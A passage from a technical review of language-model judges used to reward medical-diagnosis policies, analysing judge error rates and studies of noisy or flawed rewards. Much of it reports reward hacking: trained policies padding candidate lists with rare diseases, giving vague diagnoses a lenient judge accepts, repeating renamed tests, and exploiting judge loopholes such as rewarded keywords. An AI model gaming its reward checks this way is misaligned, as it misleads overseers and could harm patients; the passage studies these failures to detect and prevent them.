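| 5% | 95% | 0.63 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, so differences in how often the graded models were right could explain much of the range from 0.59 to 0.88 that a 2026 scoping review reported across ten studies. Kappa can also rise within one training run as the policy improves, even though the judge has not changed.

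Kappa also does not distinguish strict judges from lenient ones. In the French test by Belmadani and colleagues, GPT-5.1 erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, while MedGemma-27B was equally prone to both kinds of error. Yet their kappas, calculated from their error rates, are similar, at 0.33 and 0.39. If used to assign rewards, GPT-5.1 would fail to reward most correct answers, while MedGemma would reward many incorrect ones.

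Most of the comparisons with physicians do not separate the two kinds of error, but the pathology diagnoses allow a rough estimate. The expert graded 50 cases and marked 36 percent of the nine models' final diagnoses correct. The three judges marked about 40 percent correct on the full test set, after adjustment for the mix of Chinese and English cases. For candidate lists, both figures were about 58 percent. The judges may therefore have been slightly lenient on final diagnoses, possibly because their prompt also allowed "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis. But the two sets of cases are not the same, and the difference could be due to chance because the expert graded only 50 cases.

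### The same answers under three judges

Hua and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5 to grade the same answers from nine models, and the results depended heavily on the judge. For five of the nine models, the table shows the share of 110 English cases in which each judge found the correct diagnosis in the model's candidate list. The second row shows the 7-billion-parameter policy that the team trained with its rank-sensitive reward.

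| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Max | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiagAgent-14B | 65.5% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Hua and colleagues' policy | 60.9% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.4% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 53.6% | 54.5% | 50.0% |

The choice of judge can change which model appears better. DiagAgent ranks first of the nine models with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and seventh with GPT-5. The two judges' verdicts must differ on at least 23 of its 110 lists. DiagAgent scores almost 5 points higher than the team's own policy with DeepSeek-R1, but 12 points lower with GPT-5 and 15 points lower with Qwen2.5-Max.

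No judge scores the same model higher in every comparison. On final diagnoses for the same English cases, the order reverses again, with GPT-5 putting DiagAgent ahead by 32.7 to 28.2 percent and the other two judges putting the team's policy ahead. The expert also scored the team's policy higher, by 68 to 56 percent for candidate lists and 34 to 26 percent for final diagnoses, but 40 of the 50 cases the expert judged were Chinese.

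This was not apparent from the kappas for candidate lists, which were 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.74 for each of the other two judges and made the three look nearly interchangeable. Kappa summarizes all the graded answers, so a judge can agree well with an expert overall while grading one model's answers unusually. The judges differed most over DiagAgent on English cases, and only ten of the expert's cases were in English.

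It is unclear why the judges disagreed so much about DiagAgent's lists. Their scores for Qwen2.5-72B varied by only two points, so a constant difference in strictness does not explain the disagreement. DiagAgent may have named more conditions that were close to the right diagnosis but did not match it exactly, and the judges may have disagreed about what counts as close.

Such reversals don't always happen. In Johannesburg, all three jury models put GPT-5.1 first and ranked the ten language models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two jury models.

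### When training changes the answers

A comparison with physicians measures a judge's error rate only on the model answers used in that comparison. The overall rate is an average over many kinds of answer, so it can change as training makes some kinds more common and others less common.

Suppose a judge accepts 30 percent of vague wrong diagnoses, such as "metastatic tumor", and 2 percent of specific wrong ones. If one in twenty wrong answers is vague when physicians check the judge, its false positive rate is 3.4 percent. If training then makes half of the wrong answers vague, the rate rises to 16 percent, even though the judge hasn't changed. This shift is plausible because training reinforces the answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones.

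The policy trained by Hua and colleagues may have learned to write the kind of answer that Qwen models accept. Its training judge was Qwen2.5-32B, which is closely related to Qwen2.5-Max. On the English candidate lists, Qwen2.5-Max scored the policy 10 points higher than the other two judges did on average. For the other eight models, this difference ranged from −1 to 6 points. On the 276 Chinese cases, however, the difference for the policy was 4 points, which was typical of all nine models, so the English result may be a coincidence.

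The policy in that project is itself a Qwen2.5 model, so a judge from the same family might favor its answers. Philipp and colleagues tested five models as judges of their own flashcard answers. Four accepted their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own less often. Judges were also generous to other models from their family in five of six comparisons.

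This result may not reflect favoritism, because a judge that is lenient toward everyone would also accept its own answers more often than other judges do, and the analysis does not correct for general leniency. In Johannesburg, Bassett and colleagues found no sign that jury models preferred their own diagnoses. TrustMed-RL reduces the risk of favoritism by using a GPT model to judge a Qwen policy, but the judge's errors could still become more common as the policy changes.

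None of the five comparisons reports a judge's agreement with physicians separately for answers from before and after training. Hua and colleagues compared the expert only with the three larger models that scored the finished policy, not with the judge that produced their rewards.

Zhan and colleagues had two senior physicians review 200 consultations in which the automated scoring had accepted the final diagnosis. The physicians saw the whole consultation and the reference label, and rated how well the model had interpreted and used the evidence. They gave 83 percent of the consultations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the model based its claims on findings it had actually received. The ratings did not cover whether the diagnosis matched the label. Asking the physicians this too would have given an estimate of how many accepted diagnoses were wrong.

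## What judge errors do to the training signal

A judge that is sometimes wrong can still train a good policy if its mistakes are random, because they largely cancel out over the thousands of rewards the policy learns from. Mistakes that recur whenever the policy gives a certain kind of answer do not cancel, and a judge's overall error rate counts both kinds together.

### Random errors

Let a be the judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. Errors are random if the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer and equally likely to reject every correct one, whatever the wording or the case. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

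expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

The first term is the same for every answer, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. With a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent, the difference is 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. Correct answers receive more reward on average as long as a + b is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the grades contain no information about correctness, and if it is higher, wrong answers receive more reward on average.

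*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how judge errors affect GRPO. In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The analysis predicts that training eventually eliminates wrong answers if J is positive, so random errors slow training without changing the final accuracy. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. The prediction for positive J holds only if the policy sometimes gives the correct answer, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. If training also penalizes the policy for drifting from the original model, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors lower the final accuracy too.

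Dividing by σ makes the two kinds of error affect training differently. When most answers are wrong, a perfect judge gives few rewards and σ is small. False positives add rewards and make σ larger, whereas false negatives make it smaller. For a policy that is right 15 percent of the time, a J of 0.85 gives an advantage gap of 2.55 if all the errors are false negatives, but only 1.90 if they are all false positives. For a policy that is right 85 percent of the time, the two numbers swap. Policies that diagnose rare diseases are usually wrong more often than right, so false positives should slow their learning more than false negatives do.

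Rad and colleagues tested their predictions on code. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped unit-test verdicts at fixed rates. Unit tests are short checks of whether a program works. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, that share was 12.8 percent.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
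| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned something even when the tests rejected 70 percent of its correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability once J was slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, as the formula predicts for a model that is mostly wrong. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their analysis of the last stage of training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, that progress is faster when there are no false negatives. The models never came close to that stage. The runs with errors were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment does not establish whether they would have caught up.

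### How many rewards go to wrong answers

Even when correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, many of the rewards can go to wrong answers. The same judge has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent. If the policy gets 15 of 100 answers right, the judge accepts 13.5 of the correct answers and 4.25 of the 85 wrong ones, so about 24 percent of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the policy gets 60 right, the judge accepts 54 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and that share is under 4 percent. At the accuracies Zhan and colleagues report for TrustMed-RL, the share with this judge would have dropped from 14 percent before reinforcement learning to 9 percent after it.

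Published error rates are often higher than in this example. The next table applies the same arithmetic to two tests described earlier. Lushnei and colleagues compared hard pairs of disease names, and Belmadani and colleagues compared medical answers in French.

| Judge and test | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | False rewards if policy is 15% right | False rewards if policy is 60% right |
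| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, genetic and rare diseases | 12.4% | 5.8% | 0.82 | 43% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cancer terms and diseases | 30.3% | 15.1% | 0.55 | 67% | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B, French answers | 28% | 28% | 0.44 | 69% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, French answers | 4% | 68% | 0.28 | 41% | 8% |

All four judges have a positive J, so a policy could learn from any of them if their errors were random. GPT-5.1 has a lower J than MedGemma, but for a policy that is right 15 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 would give a slightly larger advantage gap (1.02 against 0.92). A strict judge rejects many correct answers, but a larger share of the answers it rewards are correct. These error rates were measured on hard pairs or long answers, so a judge that mostly compares easy pairs of disease names should do better.

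Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. If the policy never gets a case right, every reward it earns on that case is a false positive. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a group of nine wrong answers has a 37 percent chance of containing at least one. If the judge accepts exactly one, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. When errors are random, this does little lasting harm, because a different wrong answer is reinforced each time and the updates tend to cancel.

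### When the same error recurs

The noise model does not hold when the judge's errors depend on the answer's wording or on the case. Suppose a young man has blood in his urine a day after developing a sore throat. The reference label is "IgA nephropathy", also known as Berger's disease, and the rubric requires the specific disease. The policy gives eight answers, two of them correct. The table compares an accurate judge with one that rejects "Berger's disease" and accepts "glomerular disease", which covers any disease of the kidney's filters. The advantages use the population standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.433 for both judges.

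| Answer | Accurate judge: reward | Advantage | Flawed judge: reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IgA nephropathy | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Berger's disease | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Glomerular disease | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Five other wrong diagnoses | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two errors swap the advantages of "Berger's disease" and "glomerular disease". The average reward is 0.25 with either judge, so a training log that tracks only average reward would not reveal the errors. J also looks acceptable at 0.33 within this group, since the flawed judge rejected one of two correct answers and accepted one of six wrong ones. A positive J means that correct answers earn higher rewards than wrong ones on average, but a particular wrong answer can still earn more than a correct one.

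If the errors were random, another group of answers to this case would probably get different errors, and over many groups "Berger's disease" would earn far more than "glomerular disease". If the errors recur, their rewards are swapped every time. Training then maximizes the probability that the judge accepts the answer, not the probability that it is correct. Drawing more answers per case doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts each answer.

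The false negative in the example does little harm, since the policy can avoid it by writing "IgA nephropathy". The false positive is more serious because "glomerular disease" fits dozens of labels. A policy could earn rewards with it on many kidney cases without learning to tell the diseases apart.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and recurring errors in a task where the right answer is always known. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With accurate grading, both improve from about 20 to 90 percent correct. The researchers then added one type of error at a time:

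| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final level |
| Correct answers rejected if they use a common formula format | Slower, with a similar final level |
| Correct answers rejected if they are in English | Much slower, then recovers |
| Wrong answers accepted if they are close to the true value | Stalls at a lower level |
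| Any answer accepted if it contains "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Any answer accepted if it contains "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

Recurring false negatives did surprisingly little damage. A grader that rejected everything in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can adapt this way only if the judge accepts some form of the correct answer. If a judge rejects every name for a rare disease, the policy gets no reward for diagnosing it.

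The two keywords had very different effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, reports final accuracies of 85.6 percent with accurate grading, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python". Egashira and colleagues found that the model trained with "Certainly" wrote the word before mostly correct working, while the model trained with "python" wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers. Further experiments with three-token phrases supported this explanation. Phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start and faded away if they were rare.

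Accepting answers close to the true value is the nearest parallel to accepting a near-miss diagnosis. A grader that did this was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the 50th update, which left almost no reward differences within groups to learn from. Another version accepted near misses only on one side of the true value. This halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the initial false positive rate, but final accuracy was worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to estimate consistently too high or too low. A judge that accepts broader disease names but not narrower ones is similarly one-sided. It makes fewer errors than a judge that accepts both, but it could push a policy toward vague diagnoses.

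Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed grader with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate grader on every tenth update prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second update. In diagnosis, the accurate grader would presumably be a physician. Grading every tenth update in a training run the size of TrustMed-RL's would mean checking about 3,700 final diagnoses.

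### Errors in code tests

Two studies of programming tasks suggest that training can tolerate many errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for its group of 16 programs with a fixed probability. Late in training, the average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without errors. It fell by less than 1 point at error rates up to 20 percent and by 2 points at 30 percent. Each run's best score fell by 8 points at 40 percent and by 30 points at 50 percent. The estimates are uncertain. At the 20 percent error rate, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

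Training tolerates these errors because correctly rewarded groups outnumber reversed ones. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so at an error rate of 20 percent, 80 percent of the groups push the policy in the right direction and 20 percent push it equally hard in the wrong one, leaving 60 percent of the correct signal on average. But a diagnosis judge would produce this pattern only if, in each affected case, it accepted every wrong diagnosis and rejected every correct one. Even a wrong reference label would not cause that, because most wrong diagnoses would not match it either.

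Errors that affect answers individually are more realistic, and they lower the score more. At an error rate of 10 percent, reversing whole groups reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, reversing the results of single programs reduced it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results reduced it to 0.854. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

The team also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end, although the judge's grades kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. There was only one run per judge, and the judges graded different policies, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Still, the poor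 result came from a real judge making its own errors, and a study using only reversed groups would have missed it.

A small check outside programming used graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Scores rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with accurate grading, to 0.604 with 5 percent grading errors, and to 0.603 with 30 percent. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied recurring errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Each problem in a popular Python collection comes with about three tests, which consistently miss the same bugs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems, five times with the original tests and five times with about 105 extra tests per problem in their place. Each run had 400 updates. Zhang chose the main comparison and the acceptable margin before seeing the results.

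The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the extra tests did. But on new problems, scored with the extra tests, the model trained with the original tests was only 0.20 points worse than the one trained with the extra tests. The 90 percent interval was from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, well inside the margin of 1.5 points. Almost half of the additional reward went to programs that were definitely wrong, and much of the rest went to programs that failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests.

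Zhang could predict which problems would produce false rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards in training. On problems with known gaps in their tests, 46 percent of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 percent on the others. The same procedure could work for diagnosis. A team could collect the untrained policy's answers to each case, have physicians check the ones the judge accepts, and find the cases with unreliable rewards before training.

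The false rewards probably did little harm because the wrong programs had little in common. The problem with the most confirmed wrong programs over training had 55, all different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of false positives did not grow. Yet in 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong code received a positive advantage. Zhang found similar patterns in two other model families.

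This result is less reassuring for diagnoses than for programs. A wrong program is usually specific to one problem, but a policy can give the same vague disease name in hundreds of cases. If the judge accepts that name each time, the updates reinforcing it accumulate.

### Judges of medical answers

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied tasks closer to medicine. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, and on similar legal and financial tasks. Twelve language models served as judges during training. The study used three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as the standard for assessing both the judges' grades and the trained Qwen3 models.

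The table shows results on the harder HealthBench questions for six of the twelve judges. F1 here measures agreement with the stronger models on individual criteria. The last two columns show the scores of policies with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Judge in training | F1 | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
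| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with the stronger models poorly predicted how useful it would be for training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of 0.76, but the larger policy scored 0.34 after training with Gemma and 0.08 after training with Qwen, half its score before training. Qwen3 8B was judging a copy of itself in that run, but it also ruined the two smaller policies, so self-judging does not fully explain the failure. The team did not find the cause. Very weak judges were also risky. With LFM2 24B, the smallest policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

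Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the medical, legal and financial tests, policies trained with Gemma scored 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each test. But the team chose Gemma after seeing these results, and they did not train a policy with any of the three strongest models.

Judge errors would probably do more harm in diagnosis than they did in these experiments. A typical task in these collections has 11 to 18 criteria, and the reward is a weighted total, so one wrong verdict changes it only a little and several can cancel out. The reward for a diagnosis usually depends on a single verdict, so an error changes it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The HealthBench study by Plesner and colleagues also did not test whether the policies had learned to exploit their judges. On the legal and financial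 tasks, the average answer grew to almost the maximum length with every judge, which could be because answers became more thorough or because the judges preferred longer ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the form of an error matters more than its rate, and this explains many of the apparent contradictions. In one mathematics experiment they review, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In another, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The errors in the second experiment are of a different kind because they reward wrong answers that the model already tends to give. Something similar could happen in diagnosis if a language model writes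 the reference labels and makes the same mistakes as the policy.

Random errors can also cause large losses. A study that fixed the training length and penalized drift from the original model found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training setup may explain part of the loss, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4.

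The evidence on how accurate a judge needs to be is also mixed. In one comparison of judges for mathematics, those with 81 percent accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92 percent or more improved it. On HealthBench, judges with 65 to 79 percent accuracy clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter policy, apart from the failure with Qwen3 8B. A plausible reason for the difference is that a mathematics answer gets one verdict, while a HealthBench answer gets several. If so, diagnosis is closer to mathematics. GPT-4o's 94.5 percent accuracy on the exam questions of Chen and colleagues would be enough, but the best judge's 77.6 percent on the French medical answers would not.

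Another medical study in the review found that a weak judge can become less accurate as training proceeds. At the start of training, the judge wrongly accepted 10.3 percent of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent of met ones. Among criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 39 to 65 percent over training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. A policy can improve overall even if many of its newest rewards are false, so the finding is compatible with the good results with Gemma, but it is a reason to check the judge again during training.

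Knowing a judge's average error rates is not enough to repair its rewards. If the judge accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, subtracting a from every reward and dividing by 1 − a − b makes the expected reward equal to true correctness. But this shifts and scales all rewards equally, so GRPO's advantages don't change. Corrections applied after the advantages are computed can work. In mathematics, one such correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats. The same type of correction failed on the model's own wrong answers, even with the true error rates.

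Some models improve even with meaningless rewards. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The effect was small or absent in Llama models. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test questions before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and TrustMed-RL's policy is also a Qwen model. Improvement after training is therefore weaker evidence of a good judge than it seems, unless a run with random rewards does not produce the same improvement.

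None of these experiments trained a policy on judgments of whether two disease names match. The controlled results come from arithmetic and code, the comparison of wrong reference answers comes from mathematics, and the medical results come from rubrics with many criteria. Zhang's design would suit such an experiment well. A team could train the same policy twice on the same cases, once with an ordinary judge and once with a more careful one, and have physicians grade the diagnoses each version makes on new cases.

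## How a trained model exploits the judge

If a judge keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer, the policy can earn more reward without diagnosing any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This requires no intent, because GRPO reinforces such answers when the policy occasionally produces them by chance.

### Rare diseases and vague categories

Hua and colleagues saw this when they trained their pathology policy to list up to ten candidate diagnoses. The policy added rare diseases to every list, gave some diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex, and named categories broad enough to fit many diseases.

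Padding a list works when wrong guesses near the bottom carry no penalty. Suppose the policy puts the same rare tumor in tenth place in every case and is right once in a hundred cases. With a hit-or-miss reward, the guess earns the full reward of 1 in that one case and loses nothing in the other 99. With the rank-sensitive reward, a correct diagnosis in tenth place earns about 0.001 at most, so the policy should gain little from the same habit. GRPO would reinforce an answer with that tiny reward as strongly as one with a full reward if the other answers in the group earned nothing, but differences in the bonus of 0.1 for requesting useful tests would often outweigh it. Hua and colleagues do not say which reward they were using when they noticed the padding.

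They trace the habit to "corner cases in the training data". The cases came from a pathology journal and a teaching website, which probably favor unusual diseases, so a rare diagnosis would be right more often there than in an ordinary hospital.

A vague diagnosis can earn a much higher reward than padding because the model can list it first. If the judge accepts true but incomplete answers, "metastatic tumor" earns the top reward whether the patient has metastatic liver cancer, melanoma or kidney cancer.

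### Comparing answers with known wrong alternatives

Hua and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to stop both behaviors and added a penalty of 0.3. The penalty applies if any candidate diagnosis is too vague, names a disease that does not exist, or clearly contradicts the label, such as testicular cancer when the label is ovarian cancer.

The vagueness check uses the differential diagnoses in the original case report, which are the true diagnosis and the similar diseases that the pathologist ruled out. The judge must reject a candidate that matches most of them. Suppose the label is "Kaposi sarcoma", a cancer that forms abnormal blood vessels, and the report also discusses three other blood vessel growths. The alternatives in this table are made up for illustration.

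| Candidate | Kaposi sarcoma | Angiosarcoma | Spindle cell hemangioma | Pyogenic granuloma | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaposi sarcoma | Match | No | No | No | Correct |
| Vascular tumor | Match | Match | Match | Match | Too vague |
| Sarcoma | Match | Match | No | No | Not caught |

The check uses the judge's leniency to catch vague answers. A judge loose enough to accept "vascular tumor" for Kaposi sarcoma will probably accept it for angiosarcoma too, and that second match shows that the answer is too vague. But this works only if the report mentions an alternative that the vague answer also fits. If the pathologist had considered melanoma and scar tissue instead, "vascular tumor" would match only the label and pass. Only 384 of the 959 training cases list alternatives, so in the other 60 percent the judge has none to compare the answer with.

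The judge can also miss contradictions because it does not see the case. It can reject an answer of testicular cancer when the label is ovarian cancer, since the label reveals the patient's sex. But if the label is "lymphoma" and the patient is a man, the judge has no information that rules out ovarian cancer.

The prompt is also unclear about lists that contain both a correct diagnosis and a forbidden one. Its rules put the check for forbidden diagnoses first, so a list with the right answer on top and one vague category in ninth place would lose 0.3 instead of earning 0.71. But the output instructions tell the judge to report a match whenever one candidate is correct, so the reward depends on which instruction the judge follows.

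Hua and colleagues do not measure whether the remedy works. Their comparison of rewards varies only the credit for the correct diagnosis and its position, so it includes no run without the penalty. They also do not count vague or contradictory answers before and after adding the penalty. The test scores do not show whether it works either, because the prompt for the test judges does not check for vagueness and accepts a close approximation of the true diagnosis.

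One published example suggests that the habits persisted. A 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid, and the label was "Kaposi sarcoma". The trained policy listed ten candidates, none of which was Kaposi sarcoma. Eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor", "metastatic mesenchymal tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign lump of fat that does not spread. The policy reached the right diagnosis after a test found the virus that causes it. Hua and colleagues present the case as a vague first answer that later evidence refined, but the first list looks like what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

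### Renamed tests and similar diagnoses

A policy that orders tests can also exploit the reward for ordering them. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter policy on 2,896 simulated patients based on published case reports. The policy orders at most one test per turn for up to eight turns, then names a disease. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1, and ordering the tests that appear in the case report earns up to 0.4 more.

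During training, the policy sometimes ordered the same test again under a different name. Hsu and colleagues added a repetition penalty based on a language model's rating of how much the ordered tests overlap. Its weight is only 0.02, but the penalty can determine the update when the consultations in a group are otherwise equally good. Hsu and colleagues do not report how often the policy repeated tests before or after the change, or how a run without the penalty compares.

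The paper also doesn't explain why the policy repeated tests. It may have done so because repeating a test was safer than trying a new one. The test reward divides the number of useful documented tests by the number of different tests that appear in either the policy's orders or the case report. A new test that the report doesn't mention raises the denominator and lowers the reward. A repeat leaves the reward unchanged if the program recognizes both names, and it could earn extra credit if the report lists one test under two names.

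Partial credit for similar answers caused a clearer failure. Hsu and colleagues rewarded diagnoses and tests for being close in meaning to the correct ones, as measured by a model that converts text into numbers. The policy quickly settled on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. It also ordered tests that sounded like the right ones but served different purposes. Hsu and colleagues then went back to an all-or-nothing reward for the diagnosis. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, accepting numbers close to the true value stopped a model from improving.

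The policy also tended to order the same common test panels for every patient, much like the pathology policy, which added rare diseases to every list. Adding a small term to the training objective to favor varied choices prevented this.

### More of the same mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how exploitation grows during training. In its medical experiment, described earlier, the share of false credits among newly credited criteria rose from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. These shares are probably too low, because a credit counted as false only if three leading models all rejected it.

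The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved at first. Its HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates, but by update 450 it had lost a quarter of the improvement. The judge's rewards did not reflect this decline and were at or near their highest when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In 36 percent of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge matched the answer at the wrong level of detail. Most answers in this last group were merely on the right topic, and the rest named a related but different concept. This group is the closest measured equivalent of accepting "glomerular disease" for IgA nephropathy, or one subtype for another.

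The mix of causes behind the false credits hardly changed during training, and it was similar for both judges even though GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits. The policy seems to have triggered more of the judge's existing mistakes instead of discovering new ones. If diagnosis works the same way, a team could find most of the judge's weak points before training.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. When strong models graded the answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy, but without the rubric they preferred the original one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so adding material raised the score even when the judge applied every rule correctly. An accuracy rule that ignores extra diagnoses has the same weakness.

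Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy already writes as if it had the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the point where the three leading models rated the policy highest.

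### Which flaw the policy finds first

Testing a judge alone does not show which of its flaws a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts this from *exposure*, which is how often the policy produces a given kind of flawed answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A kind of flawed answer that the judge always accepts therefore has zero exposure if the policy never produces it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per update gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per update.

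They tested this in mathematics, where a hidden program could check every answer. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The flaws they studied were judges' tendencies to accept 14 kinds of answer that contained no solution, such as meaningless symbols or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind of answer and how often the policy wrote it.

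Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 groups, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning data, and together they replaced about a quarter of it. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy ends up exploiting once it produces several of them, but not that a policy would start writing empty answers by itself.

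Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to spread rapidly was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's frequency and its acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs it had neither. Six further runs, each with two planted patterns that made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, also went as predicted.

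A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was right 93.3 percent of the time, and the policy exploited it in only one run.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The judges accepted the planted answers equally often on easy problems, but most other answers in the group also earned a reward there. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems (1.7 to 2.0) as on easy ones (0.7 to 0.8), on average. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

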